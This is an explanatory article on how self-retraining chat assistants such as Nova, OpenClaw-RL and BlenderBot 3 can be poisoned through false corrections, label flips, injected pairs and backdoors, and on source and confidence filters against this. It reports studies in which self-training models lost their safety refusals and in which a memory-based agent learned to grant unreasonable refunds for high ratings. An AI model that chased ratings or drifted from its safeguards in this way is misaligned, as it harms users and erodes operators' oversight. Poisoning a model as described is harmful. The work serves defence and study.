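# Poisoned preference pairs in self-improving AI assistants, and filtering them by source and confidence

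## How a conversation becomes a preference pair, and how the pair changes a model

A chat assistant runs on a language model, a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Those probabilities depend on billions of numbers, the model's weights, which training adjusts. One common form of training uses *preference pairs*, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a label that marks the better answer as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers have usually paid annotators to make these comparisons. Conversations with users are a cheaper and much larger source, because users often tell the assistant when an answer was bad.

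A *self-improving assistant* is one that its operator retrains, by hand or automatically, on data from its own use. Anyone who takes part in its conversations can therefore influence the model. Some people may supply *poisoned pairs*, which they place or alter on purpose to make the trained model behave as they want. Many more will supply *low-quality pairs*, which are wrong or misleading without any intent to harm. Researchers have begun to find out by experiment how few bad pairs it takes to change a model and how well simple filters keep them out. The answers depend on how conversations become pairs and how training on those pairs changes the model's weights.

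### From the chat log to the stored pair

R's *I built the personal AI that OpenClaw should have been* gives an example from Nova, an open-source assistant that R wrote. A user asks for the capital of Australia, the assistant answers Sydney, and the user corrects it to Canberra. The chat log now contains a prompt, a bad answer and the information needed to write a better one.

Such a correction is unusually informative because it contains the right answer. Votes carry less information. If an interface shows two answers and the user picks one, the result is already a preference pair, but a thumbs-down on a single answer supplies only the rejected answer, and the developer must find or generate the chosen one. An edit supplies both, with the user's revised text as the chosen answer and the assistant's draft as the rejected one. A user who ignores an answer and asks again in other words was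 probably dissatisfied, so a developer can label the first answer as rejected and the answer to the second attempt as chosen. Learning from rephrased requests is older than the training method that now uses them. *A scalable framework for learning from implicit user feedback* (2020) describes software that searched the live logs of a conversational assistant for rephrased requests and labelled new training data from them.

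Such signals are common. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, annotated 223 conversations by hand and found 101 pieces of explicit feedback. Of these, 37 were repeated or rephrased requests, 18 were corrections that explained how to fix the mistake, and only 9 were praise. Praise may also be a poor guide. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that users often praised a model for complying with improper requests, sometimes to coax it into going further.

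Software has to detect a correction before it can become training data. Nova screens each message for phrases such as "that's wrong" or "actually", then asks a language model whether the message really is a correction. The second check is needed because "actually" also appears in messages that correct nothing, such as a remark about having pasta tonight. Detectors make many mistakes. The one that Don-Yehiya and colleagues built in 2024 flagged 134 passages in the hand-annotated conversations, 58 of them correctly, a precision of 0.43. Many of the others were debatable, and a current model would presumably do better, but any false alarm can still produce a preference pair when the user had no complaint.

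A genuine correction may also be unsuitable for general training. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan, the vegan recipe is better for that person, but not for everyone who asks about pasta. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) used a language model to sort feedback from real conversations by whether it should apply to all future users with the same question. The model classified 47.9% of the feedback that way, and a human reviewer accepted 86.1% of a sample of its classifications.

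The correction may also be false. If the assistant had answered Canberra and the user had insisted on Sydney, the same software could have recorded Sydney as the preferred answer and Canberra as the rejected one.

The next step is to write the chosen answer. This is trivial when the answer is a capital city, but a long answer needs a proper revision. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave a model its own unsatisfactory answer and the user's follow-up message, asked it for a rewrite, and paired the rewrite (chosen) with the original (rejected). *ThoughtTrace* (2026) also has a model rewrite answers using the user's next message. A rewrite can be worse than the original, so Jin and colleagues used a reward model, which is trained to score answers, to discard rewrites that scored below the original. They then filtered the rest for quality. Training raised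 the score on their user-based evaluation by 23.4 points with the filtering and by 2.5 points without it. The data had not been deliberately poisoned, so ordinary noise was enough to remove most of the benefit when it was left unfiltered.

Filters of this kind rely on one model to judge another's answers, and errors in that judgement can admit wrong pairs and discard right ones. In their 2026 experiments, Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers and had a model repair them, once with a user's feedback and once without. They then looked at the cases where only the repair made with feedback had fixed the error. A stronger judge model preferred the correct repair 80.9% of the time when a small model had made the repairs, but only 54.6% when a large one had. The figures from real conversations were lower, 54% and 34%, but they deserve less weight because the automatic check of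 which answer had solved the problem agreed poorly with human annotators.

The rule that assigns the labels can also be wrong. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) labels the assistant's first response in a conversation as chosen and its next response as rejected, on the grounds that the first addresses the prompt most directly. This produced 65,606 pairs from 26,621 conversations, and the paper limits the rule to succinct, objective dialogues. In the Australian exchange, if the assistant accepted the correction and answered Canberra, the rule would label Sydney as the better answer.

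Nova stores the finished pair as one entry in a text file, with the query, the chosen sentence about Canberra, the rejected sentence about Sydney and a timestamp. Anyone who can write to that file can add an entry or swap the chosen and rejected sentences. The sample entry that R prints has no field for *provenance*, a record of where data came from and what it was derived from. Once at least 50 new pairs have accumulated, Nova can train a new model on them, compare it with the old one on held-out questions, and deploy it if it wins more than half of the comparisons. This test helps guard against a general decline, but it cannot reveal a change confined to a question it leaves out.

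### What the pair does to the weights

Nova trains by *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, and it measures the change against a *reference model*, normally a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this training began. Write π for the probability that the model in training gives to an answer and π_ref for the probability that the reference model gives to it. The *margin* of a pair is

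m = β × [ log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)) ]

The margin is thus how much more the model in training favours the chosen answer over the rejected one than the reference model does, scaled by β. The loss for the pair, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ(m), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, so a large positive margin gives a loss near zero and a large negative margin gives a large loss. The developer sets the positive constant β, which controls how strongly training holds the model to the reference. Suppose β is 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of the Canberra answer and halved that of the Sydney answer. Then m = 0.5 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.69. With a β of 0.1, the same change would give a margin of only 0.14, and the model would have to move much further from the reference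 to reach the same loss.

Training proceeds in small steps that reduce the loss. The step that a single pair calls for is proportional to

β × σ(−m) × [ ∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected) ]

The bracket gives the direction of change in the model's weights that most quickly makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) scales the pair's update in that direction. When training starts, the model and the reference are identical, so every margin is zero and every pair has a factor of 0.5. After that, the factors differ from pair to pair.

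Let the model have learned to favour Canberra over Sydney by some margin, and compare a further pair that favours Canberra with one that favours Sydney:

| Margin already learned for Canberra | Weight of a pair that agrees | Weight of a pair that contradicts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 55 |

At a margin of 2, the contradicting pair affects the model about seven times as strongly as the other pair. This comparison is exact if both pairs contain the same two sentences, because the brackets are then equal and opposite and only the weights differ.

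DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly because the model has little left to learn from pairs it already ranks correctly, whereas a pair it ranks wrongly may be a correction from the user. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weighting, the language model could degenerate. But the formula doesn't distinguish true corrections from false ones. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that strong updates on wrongly ranked pairs help when the labels are good, but that wrongly labelled pairs are likely to be among those that receive them. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, call the weighting risky for the same reason and propose a loss that reduces the weight again when a label strongly contradicts the model's ranking. Ordinary DPO never makes this reduction. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human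 Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, prove that the influence of a wrongly labelled pair in DPO stays bounded but does not fade to zero, however badly the pair conflicts with everything else the model has learned.

A single false pair can outweigh seven true ones only while the model favours the true answer, and its advantage shrinks as that preference weakens. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) shows where the true and false pairs balance. If a share q of the labels on a given comparison favours one answer, the best margin for that answer is log(q / (1 − q)). So if thirty users correct Sydney to Canberra and one prankster does the reverse, the margin settles at log 30, or about 3.4, in favour of Canberra. The prankster limits the margin, but false labels would have to outnumber true ones on that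 comparison to change the answer.

The result is idealised, since it assumes that the model learns each comparison separately and trains on it for as long as necessary. It is still worrying in practice, because a few false pairs are the majority on a question that nobody else asks, however small their share of the whole dataset. Honest pairs will far outnumber them if thousands of people ask the question.

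Here, "contradicts" refers only to what the model has learned since the reference copy was made. Even if a model gives Canberra a probability of 99% before training begins, a pair that favours Sydney starts at a margin of zero and a weight of 0.5, like any other pair. If the operator takes a fresh reference copy at the start of each round of retraining, every margin returns to zero, so earlier training neither adds to a false pair's initial weight nor gives the model special protection from it.

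### Kinds of poison and kinds of attacker

The simplest way to poison preference data is the *label flip*, which swaps the chosen and rejected answers in an existing pair without changing their wording. A flip removes the original pair's effect on training and adds an effect in the opposite direction. The weights of these two effects, σ(−m) and σ(m), add up to one at every margin. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) proves that in a simplified, log-linear model each flip shifts the gradient by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned so far, and uses this result to build an attack. An *injected pair* is a new pair that the attacker adds to the dataset after writing the prompt and both answers.

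An attacker can use either flips or injections to plant a *backdoor*, which is trained behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger, such as an odd phrase. Backdoors are hard to notice because ordinary tests do not contain the trigger. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) planted them in small image classifiers. The attacks succeeded in at least 96.7% of trials in every condition, while accuracy on normal images fell by at most 3.3 percentage points. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) describes a method that installs an image backdoor by flipping labels alone, without altering the pictures. Both results are about image classifiers, and their numbers do not carry over to language models. Preference data is also vulnerable, and one attack exploits DPO's weighting to plant a backdoor with half a percent of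 the data.

That last figure is a *poison rate*, the share of training pairs that are poisoned, while the *poison count* is the number of poisoned pairs. Fifty poisoned pairs are 0.5% of a dataset of 10,000 and 0.05% of one of 100,000. The distinction matters for a personal assistant. If it retrains on a batch of 50 pairs, five false corrections, which take a few minutes to type, produce a poison rate of 10%.

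How much an attacker can do depends on their access. Someone who can edit the dataset, such as an insider or an intruder on the machine that stores it, can do the most, because they can read all the pairs, work out which labels would do the most damage if flipped, and flip only those. An outside labelling firm has similar but more limited power, because it controls the labels but not the texts.

A person who contributes whole pairs, for example to a public collection that a developer later downloads, chooses the prompt, both answers, the label, and any trigger in those pairs. They cannot change anyone else's data.

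An ordinary user can only chat and vote. The assistant writes the answers, and the user's message must pass through the detector, the rewriting step and the filters before it reaches the training file. How much this limits an attacker depends on the design. If votes are the only signal, the attacker must first get the assistant to produce the text they want to vote for. But in a system that learns from corrections, the user's claim supplies the content of the chosen answer, so someone who lies to the assistant about the capital of Australia comes close to writing the pair themselves.

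HeliosNova (2026), the account that publishes Nova's code, lists two defences against poisoned training data. A *channel gate* lets only interactions from listed *source channels* become training pairs. A source channel is the route by which a message reached the assistant, such as a local terminal, a private chat, a group chat or a web page. A *confidence threshold* drops a pair when a score of how likely it is to be right falls below a set value. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026) uses a simple, related rule, keeping a pair only if a judge model scores the chosen answer at least 0.5 above the rejected one.

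## Nova and OpenClaw-RL: two assistants that train on their own conversations

Nova is a small project. HeliosNova published the code on 15 March 2026, and by 27 March it had ten GitHub stars. Nova runs on a home computer with a large graphics card, and its owner can talk to it in a browser or over Discord, Telegram, WhatsApp and Signal. It was released after OpenClaw, a personal assistant that collected 216,000 stars in six weeks, was attacked through 341 malicious add-ons. OpenClaw does not retrain itself, but also in March a Princeton group released OpenClaw-RL, a system that retrains it from its conversations, and measured how quickly it adapts to a user. Nova's developer has published no such measurements but names two defences against poisoned pairs.

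### What the developer has disclosed about the gates

The public description of both gates is one line long. R's security table gives "Channel gating + confidence threshold for DPO pairs" as Nova's protection against training-data poisoning, and HeliosNova's README has almost the same wording. Neither text lists the channels that may contribute, defines the confidence score or gives the threshold. The README refers operators to a separate file for the project's 150 or more settings, so the details may be there or in the code. The 0.8 cut-off in both texts belongs to another feature, which stores high-scoring answers so that Nova can imitate them later.

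We can't tell what the threshold would stop unless the score is defined. The score might come from the language model that confirms corrections, which reads the exchange and extracts the wrong answer, the right answer and a one-sentence lesson. If that model scores how clearly the message is a correction, a confident lie will pass, because the false correction "that's wrong, it's Sydney" is as clear as a true one. If it scores how likely the correction is to be true, the score relies on the knowledge of a model that has just got the answer wrong whenever the user's correction is honest.

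The channel gate is also easy to confuse with Nova's allowlists, which determine who may talk to the assistant but not whose corrections may train it. Operators should set an allowlist for every messaging channel they enable, according to a copy of Nova's *Security Policy* in a fork of the project. The policy has no entry on training data. If everyone on a family Discord server is on the allowlist, only the channel gate could keep a teenager's jokes out of the training file.

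The gate also has to act before Nova writes the pair. The sample pair includes neither the channel nor the sender, so an operator who learns that a guest had been lying could find that guest's pairs only by matching timestamps against the chat logs. Nova's knowledge graph, a separate store of facts, does record the source or conversation each fact came from, along with the dates between which it was true.

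HeliosNova reports 1,689 automated tests, some of them simulated attacks. Such tests can confirm that the code rejects a pair from a blocked channel, but they don't measure how many plausible lies get through an open one. Apparently no one has published an experiment that sent Nova false corrections and counted how many reached the training file. R's posts describe the design and report no results from retraining.

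Even R's main example doesn't show that the training works, because a lesson in the prompt could also explain the result. Nova saves every correction as a lesson and adds relevant lessons to the prompt when a similar question arrives. In the example, Nova answers Canberra three months after the correction, and R writes that this isn't retrieval and that "the model itself got smarter". A model with unchanged weights would probably also answer Canberra if its prompt contained a note that Australia's capital is not Sydney. A false correction can affect answers in the same way, immediately and without retraining, and R mentions the two gates only in connection with DPO pairs.

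### Fifty pairs, then a comparison

Nova needs at least 50 new pairs for each training round, so a single bad pair could make up 2% of the batch. A household would need about 600 conversations to collect 50 honest pairs if its members explained the assistant's mistakes as often as the users that Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied. R does not specify whether each round also reuses older pairs, which would make the bad pair a smaller share of the batch.

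How dangerous this is depends on whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters more. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports that the share mattered in an attack on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. In that attack, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Earlier work had pointed to the absolute number. A household assistant is an easy target if the share also matters more for preference pairs, but if the number matters more, one or two poisoned pairs may achieve little even when they make up 2 or 4% of the data. The Phantom Transfer result cannot settle this for Nova, because both mixtures were 40% poison.

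After training, a language model compares the old and new models' answers, which are shown in random order so that a bias towards the first answer doesn't consistently favour one model. The new model must win a majority of the comparisons and have a positive average preference. R does not give the number of questions, and a short test is weak. With 20 questions and no ties, a new model exactly as good as the old one would win a majority 41% of the time by chance. A slightly worse model that wins 45% of comparisons in the long run would still win a majority about 25% of the time. With 200 questions, the slightly worse model would do so about 7% of the time.

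Symbio, another assistant that can run entirely on its owner's machine, also detects corrections and turns them into training data, although R claims that no other open-source project has anything close to this loop. When a tool command fails and a later attempt succeeds, Symbio can also turn the recovery into a training example.

### Learning from every reply

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) learns from more than corrections and failures. It treats whatever follows an action, whether the user's next message, a tool's output or a change on the screen, as information about the action's quality, and extracts two signals from it.

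One signal is evaluative. A judge model reads the assistant's answer and whatever came next, and returns +1, −1 or 0. The judge can vote several times, with the majority deciding. In a blog post about the project, Wang, Chen and colleagues explain that a correction means the last turn was bad and continued engagement means it was good. The judge's instructions are stricter and count any request to redo or change something against the previous answer. A tool result without an error counts in the answer's favour. The judge assesses whether the answer fulfilled the user's intent, and its instructions include no step for checking whether the user is right. If the assistant names Canberra as Australia's capital and the user insists on Sydney, the correct answer would therefore probably score −1.

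The score r then enters a standard reinforcement-learning loss:

loss = −min( ρ × r, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.28) × r ), where ρ = π(answer) / π_old(answer)

Here π_old is the model that gave the answer, and the clip function replaces any value outside the two limits with the nearer limit. With a score of +1, making the answer more probable improves the training objective until ρ reaches 1.28, and with a score of −1, making it less probable does so until ρ falls to 0.8. This limits the incentive to change an answer's probability within one batch, but the next batch starts from the updated model.

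The other signal is directive, and it uses the content of the reply. If the user complains that the assistant should have checked a file first, the judge condenses this into a hint of one to three sentences. The system adds the hint to the original prompt and asks how probable the same model would now find each token (a word or piece of a word) of the answer it gave:

advantage = log π(token | prompt + hint) − log π(token | prompt)

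Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one. This is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities, but here the teacher is the same model with the hint in its prompt. Training distills false hints too. If the prompt includes a hint that Australia's capital is Sydney, the model gives "Canberra" a lower probability, and training lowers that probability for later users who ask without the hint.

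OpenClaw-RL uses reinforcement learning and distillation, not DPO. It needs no second answer and builds no preference pairs, and the DPO margin doesn't affect how much an example counts. Experiments with poisoned preference pairs therefore don't apply directly to it, although a user's false claim can affect the weights of both Nova and OpenClaw-RL.

OpenClaw-RL classifies each request as either a main-line turn, which contains the assistant's answers and tool results, or a side turn, such as a background request to organise the assistant's memory. It trains only on main-line turns. This filter sorts requests by function rather than by sender, so it is not a channel gate, and a stranger's message in the main conversation would count as much as the owner's.

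In the personal-assistant experiments, training starts after every 16 samples, so one bad sample makes up 6.25% of a batch. The system loads the new weights as soon as they are ready, and Wang and colleagues do not describe comparing the old and new models before the switch. They also set the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model to zero, and they have the system delete its logs at each update. An operator who noticed strange behaviour a week later would have no log of the conversation that caused it.

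The experiments show how fast such a system can learn. In the first version, a language model played a student who wanted to use AI for school mathematics problems without anyone noticing. The assistant was Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The model playing the student also scored how well the assistant's first attempt at each problem suited that student. Wang and colleagues averaged these scores over 36 problems, and the average before training was 0.17.

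| Training signal | After 8 updates | After 16 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative only | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Directive only | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Eight updates of 16 samples each, about 128 samples in total, were enough for one simulated user's reactions to change the assistant's style thoroughly. It dropped bold type and numbered steps and began to write like a student. In a second experiment, a simulated teacher wanted friendly, specific comments on homework, and a visible change took 24 grading sessions. One comment grew from "Correct answer: 189 hours." into several paragraphs of praise with emoji.

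These results are encouraging if the user's wishes are reasonable, but the training doesn't require them to be. The student wanted to hide the use of AI, and the assistant learned to help. A revised version of the paper replaces this student with one who wants to understand the method, and adds a teaching assistant as a third simulated user. The revised version also generates several hints for each sample and picks the one that least changes the model's most likely next tokens. This rule might limit the effect of an outlandish lie, although Wang and colleagues chose it to keep training stable. None of the simulated users had instructions to lie. In the revised conclusion, Wang and colleagues warn that misleading corrections may poison the model and call for stronger filtering of the training data.

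A system can learn safely from hostile conversations if the hostile party doesn't control the score. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model during conversations with an attacker, a second model that tried to make it break the rules in its instructions and adapted as the trained model improved. A separate verifier checked whether the trained model had kept the rules, and training used that verdict. With the best training method, the share of attacks the model withstood rose from 27.2% to 75.2%. The attacker's messages were useful practice because the attacker had no say in which answers counted as good, whereas in OpenClaw-RL the person who sends the next message does. Fallah and colleagues could use a verifier because the rules were explicit, but most requests to a personal assistant don't come with explicit rules for checking the answer.

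### What many rounds of retraining do

Both assistants retrain repeatedly, so small faults could add up even if nobody lies. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) looked for this in models that generate their own training tasks. Absolute-Zero has a model invent and solve coding problems, AgentGen creates planning tasks in artificial environments, and SEAgent practises computer tasks chosen based on its recent failures. Shao and colleagues gave the models standard safety tests before and after self-training, including harmful requests and requests for malicious code. Every model trained on self-generated data became less safe, and SEAgent became less safe in most categories of risk. After training, SEAgent no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided phishing sites.

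They also reran the Absolute-Zero training for 200 steps and tested the model every ten steps. Safety declined gradually throughout. No single batch caused the decline, and the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Additional safety training helped only a little. In one model, it raised the share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the level before self-training.

This evidence is indirect for Nova, since none of the three systems learned from users' corrections. The Absolute-Zero models were also base models, which usually have little safety training to lose. But AgentGen started from an ordinary instruction-following version of Llama with 70 billion weights, and its safety declined too. Training on any narrow set of tasks, such as a household's corrections, plausibly weakens habits that the tasks don't exercise.

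The paper's most dramatic figure, a fall in refusals of malicious coding requests from 99.4% to 54.4%, came from adding strategies the coding assistant had gathered on earlier tasks to its prompt. Shao and colleagues did not change the assistant's weights, so this setup is closer to Nova's lesson store than to its DPO training. Telling the assistant that its memories were only for reference brought refusals back up to 66.9%. A simulated customer-service agent with a similar memory behaved well for about 50 rounds, then granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and began to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings. This change followed a single rewarded mistake, whereas the weight-based decline was slow.

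Deliberate interference over many rounds is the subject of Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, a paper from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They imagine a company that sends people to a rival's service to pick the outputs that real users would dislike. The rival retrains its model on whatever people pick. Let p(x) be the share of output x in what the model now produces, φ the fraction of hostile users, and u(x) and h(x) how much honest and hostile users like x. If users choose from very many outputs at once, the share in the next round is

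p_next(x) = p(x) × [ (1 − φ) × e^u(x) / mean(e^u) + φ × e^h(x) / mean(e^h) ]

where the means run over the model's current outputs. An output that users like more than average becomes more common, and then the loop repeats.

Suppose half of the outputs are good and half bad, honest users favour a good one over a bad one by three to one, and hostile users do the opposite. With honest users alone, the share of good outputs rises from 50% to 75% in one round. If a fifth of users are hostile, the share rises to 65% in the first round and still approaches 100% over further rounds. If 30% are hostile, it levels off at 90%. A minority that only votes the other way slows or limits the improvement but doesn't reverse it.

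Wei and Zhang prove a more general version of the reassuring result. If hostile users' tastes correlate positively with honest users' tastes, honest users' average satisfaction (the mean of e^u) keeps rising. If the correlation is negative, this is no longer guaranteed, but the example shows that satisfaction may still rise. To prevent that, they designed attacks that choose which labels to flip.

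Wei and Zhang tested these attacks on a model that generates small pictures in ten classes, such as airplanes and ships. Simulated users ranked the classes in a fixed order, with airplanes first. In each round the model produced 50,000 pictures, and a reward model trained on preference pairs helped to select 25,000 of them for retraining. With honest labels, the model produced more and more airplanes. When Wei and Zhang flipped 20% of the pairs at random, results varied from run to run, but the model still made a reasonable number of pictures from the favourite classes. When they chose which 20% to flip, it ended up making mostly the classes that users liked least. The damage was modest after one round, when honest training gave an average reward of 6.36 and the various attacks gave between 5.47 and 5.65, but it grew over repeated rounds.

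The lay summary of *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* on the ICML site describes such manipulations as small, but a fifth of all pairs is a lot for a service with many users, while for Nova it is ten pairs out of 50. Targeted attackers must also know what honest users prefer, which a rival company could learn from its own customers and a family member would already know. However, the experiments used image models and simulated users, and nobody has shown that the same percentages apply to a chat assistant trained with DPO.

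Mixing in real pictures didn't solve the problem, because it pulled the outputs towards the mixture in the real data rather than towards what users preferred. Wei and Zhang doubt that removing outliers would work either, because unusual preferences may be genuine and their attack includes a penalty for looking abnormal. The pictures remained about as good as before, so a reviewer who looked only at their quality would not have noticed that the model was making the wrong things.

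Nova's comparison before deployment could fail in a similar way. If its held-out questions are ordinary ones, they will not reveal that a model has stopped refusing harmful requests, and a judge that rewards helpfulness might even score such a model higher. A better check would include harmful requests and always compare the new model with the original. If each version only has to beat its predecessor, a decline too small to notice in any one round can continue indefinitely. R writes that Nova tests the new model against the "base" model, but doesn't say whether that means the original or the version in use.

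## BlenderBot 3: a public chatbot that had to learn from helpers and trolls

Nova looks for damage after training, whereas Meta tried to remove hostile feedback before training. In August 2022, Meta put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion weights, on a public website for adults in the United States. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (*BlenderBot 3*, 2022) planned to retrain it in large batches on its conversations with the public, and they expected some users to be hostile. Their precedent was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users taught it to post racist and abusive messages.

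BlenderBot 3 is long obsolete, but the case is unusually well documented because Meta published conversations, filters and the results of retraining. Users could give any of the chatbot's messages a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and after a thumbs down they chose a reason from a short list. Each vote labels a single answer, so the votes are not yet preference pairs, and Meta did not train on them with DPO, which appeared only in 2023. They pose the same difficulty as preference pairs, though, because a user can fill in the feedback form correctly and still vote falsely.

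Shuster and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge a sample of messages that users had voted on. The crowdworkers agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes. A message counted as disliked if any one of three crowdworkers disliked it, so agreement with the likes was lower than it would have been under a majority vote. Nobody knew how many of the disagreements were malicious. Crowdworkers also judged 31% of the users' own messages to be bad, and a user who had sent one unsafe message was more likely than others to send another. If bad behaviour clusters in this way, a user's record helps predict how reliable their next label will be.

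### Judging a label by its author

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on a benchmark called SafetyMix. A model had to learn to classify messages as safe or unsafe from users' labels. The messages were real and had known correct labels, but the users were simulated. "Helpers" labelled messages correctly. "Trolls" made up half of the users in the main tests, and the standard troll swapped 80% of the labels. Other trolls labelled at random or called everything safe. The most deceptive was the "gaslight troll", who submitted only hard-to-recognise unsafe messages and labelled them all safe.

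The filters rely on cross-validation. The developer splits the training data into parts, trains a model on all but one part, and has it predict the labels in the part left out. A per-example filter deletes any example whose label contradicts the prediction. It works poorly on hard messages, where the model is unsure, and the model itself has learned partly from trolls. A per-user filter also considers how often the same person's other labels contradicted the predictions. Ju and colleagues combined the two kinds of evidence in a trust score:

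trust(x) = α × f(x) + (1 − α) × (average f of the same user's other examples)

Here f(x) is the probability that the model gives to the label the user chose, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the example itself counts. The filter removes examples that score below a threshold. Suppose two users label a difficult message safe, and the model gives that label a probability of 0.5. If α is 0.5, and the model gives the first user's other labels an average probability of 0.9 and the second user's 0.3, the two examples score 0.7 and 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 keeps the first user's label and drops the second's, although the model rated the message as equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

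Ju and colleagues also tried two harsher per-user filters. One discards everything from a user whose labels contradict the model too often, and the other does the same and then deletes suspicious examples from the remaining users. The table shows the final classifier's error rate, which would be about 50% with guessing.

| Filter | Helpers only | Half standard trolls | Half gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
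| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Per example | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Whole users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Trust score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Whole users, then examples | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of troll data | 4% | 8% | 5% |

The trust score halved the error that standard trolls caused and did no harm when everyone was honest. Discarding all of a user's examples worked worse than judging each example separately, because even a standard troll labeled one message in five correctly and the training set had only 200 messages. The trust score was weak against trolls who called everything unsafe, reducing the error only from 22% to 21%, while the combined filter reduced it to 10%.

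Against gaslight trolls, all three per-user filters did worse than no filter. The trust score found only 7% of these trolls' examples. Ju and colleagues suspect that the model had no correctly labelled examples of such messages to learn from, so the trolls' labels didn't conflict with anything else in the data. False preference pairs about a question that nobody else asks also have no correct pairs to conflict with.

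The evidence from the real chatbot is more limited. Ju and colleagues took 527 messages from 81 BlenderBot conversations and found that per-user scores identified bad messages better than per-message scores did. But this test did not measure whether the scores could detect false votes. It also produced a precision-recall curve, but no error rates for a retrained model.

A year later, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) tested filtering on votes in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. They used 94,428 thumbs up and down to train a reward model that classifies answers as good or bad, then removed all votes from users who disagreed too often with cross-validated predictions. This whole-user filter, not the trust score, cut the error rate from 19.3% to 18.0%. Training on 22,928 labels from paid crowdworkers instead gave an error rate of 11.2%, and adding the cleaned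 votes lowered it to 10.8%. The paid labels helped far more than the filter, though there were only about a quarter as many of them as votes. The comparison favours them somewhat, because annotators also labelled the test messages.

The gain may have been small partly because there were fewer false votes to remove than the benchmark assumed. Software classed 60,128 of 227,637 conversations as adversarial because it flagged more than 5% of their messages. Yet crowdworkers approved of 80.9% of the answers that users liked in those conversations, compared with 76.6% of the answers that got no vote. In ordinary conversations the figures were 91.7% and 84.8%. A like from a rude user was therefore a weaker sign of a good answer, but still a useful one. People who insult a chatbot may still vote honestly, and a filter that excluded them for rudeness would throw away that feedback.

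Retraining raised the share of the chatbot's responses that evaluators judged good from 85.3% to 94.4%. The reward model behind that result had learned from paid labels and existing safety datasets as well as from votes, so the improvement doesn't show that filtered votes alone would have been enough.

### When most of the raters are hostile

Cross-validation works only if honest users outnumber trolls or at least agree with each other more than trolls do. In a coordinated attack, the trolls may be more numerous and more consistent, and the model will then learn their labels and mark the helpers as suspicious. Ilagan (2023) raised this objection in *Learning to love diligent trolls* and proposed a method used in grading school essays, where several graders mark the same essay and a statistician corrects for the strict and the lenient ones.

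The method, latent class analysis, uses the labels that several users give the same message, but not the message's text. It assumes that each message belongs to one of two hidden clusters, and that each user has one probability of labeling a message "safe" if it is in the first cluster and another if it is in the second. An algorithm starts with a guess at the clusters, estimates each user's probabilities from it, uses them to improve the guess, and repeats until the values settle. If Ann and Ben usually agree and Carl usually says the opposite, the clusters are easy to find, and Carl's labels help. A troll who reverses 95% of labels is as informative as a helper who gets 95% right, as long as somebody knows to flip the troll's answers back.

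It's impossible to tell from the labels alone who the troll is, because the pattern would look the same if Carl were honest and the others were lying. Ilagan therefore assumes that the larger cluster is the safe one. This means trusting the chatbot to give acceptable answers more than half the time, instead of trusting the users.

In the experiments, 50 simulated users labelled 200 messages, and each message received five labels. When 90% of the users were trolls who reversed 95% of their labels, latent class analysis recovered the true labels with high accuracy and always beat a majority vote. The method was highly inaccurate, and sometimes did worse than the majority vote, when the same share of users labelled almost entirely at random. Ilagan lacked the computing power to run Ju and colleagues' filters on the same data, so the experiments don't show which approach is better.

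The method would work less well on preference pairs for two reasons. First, if an interface shows the two answers in random order, "the first is better" and "the second is better" will each be true about half the time, so the operator would have no larger cluster to trust and would need something else, such as a few pairs with known labels. Second, Ilagan's trolls lied regardless of content, but a group could label most pairs honestly and lie together on one topic, using its good record to get the false labels accepted.

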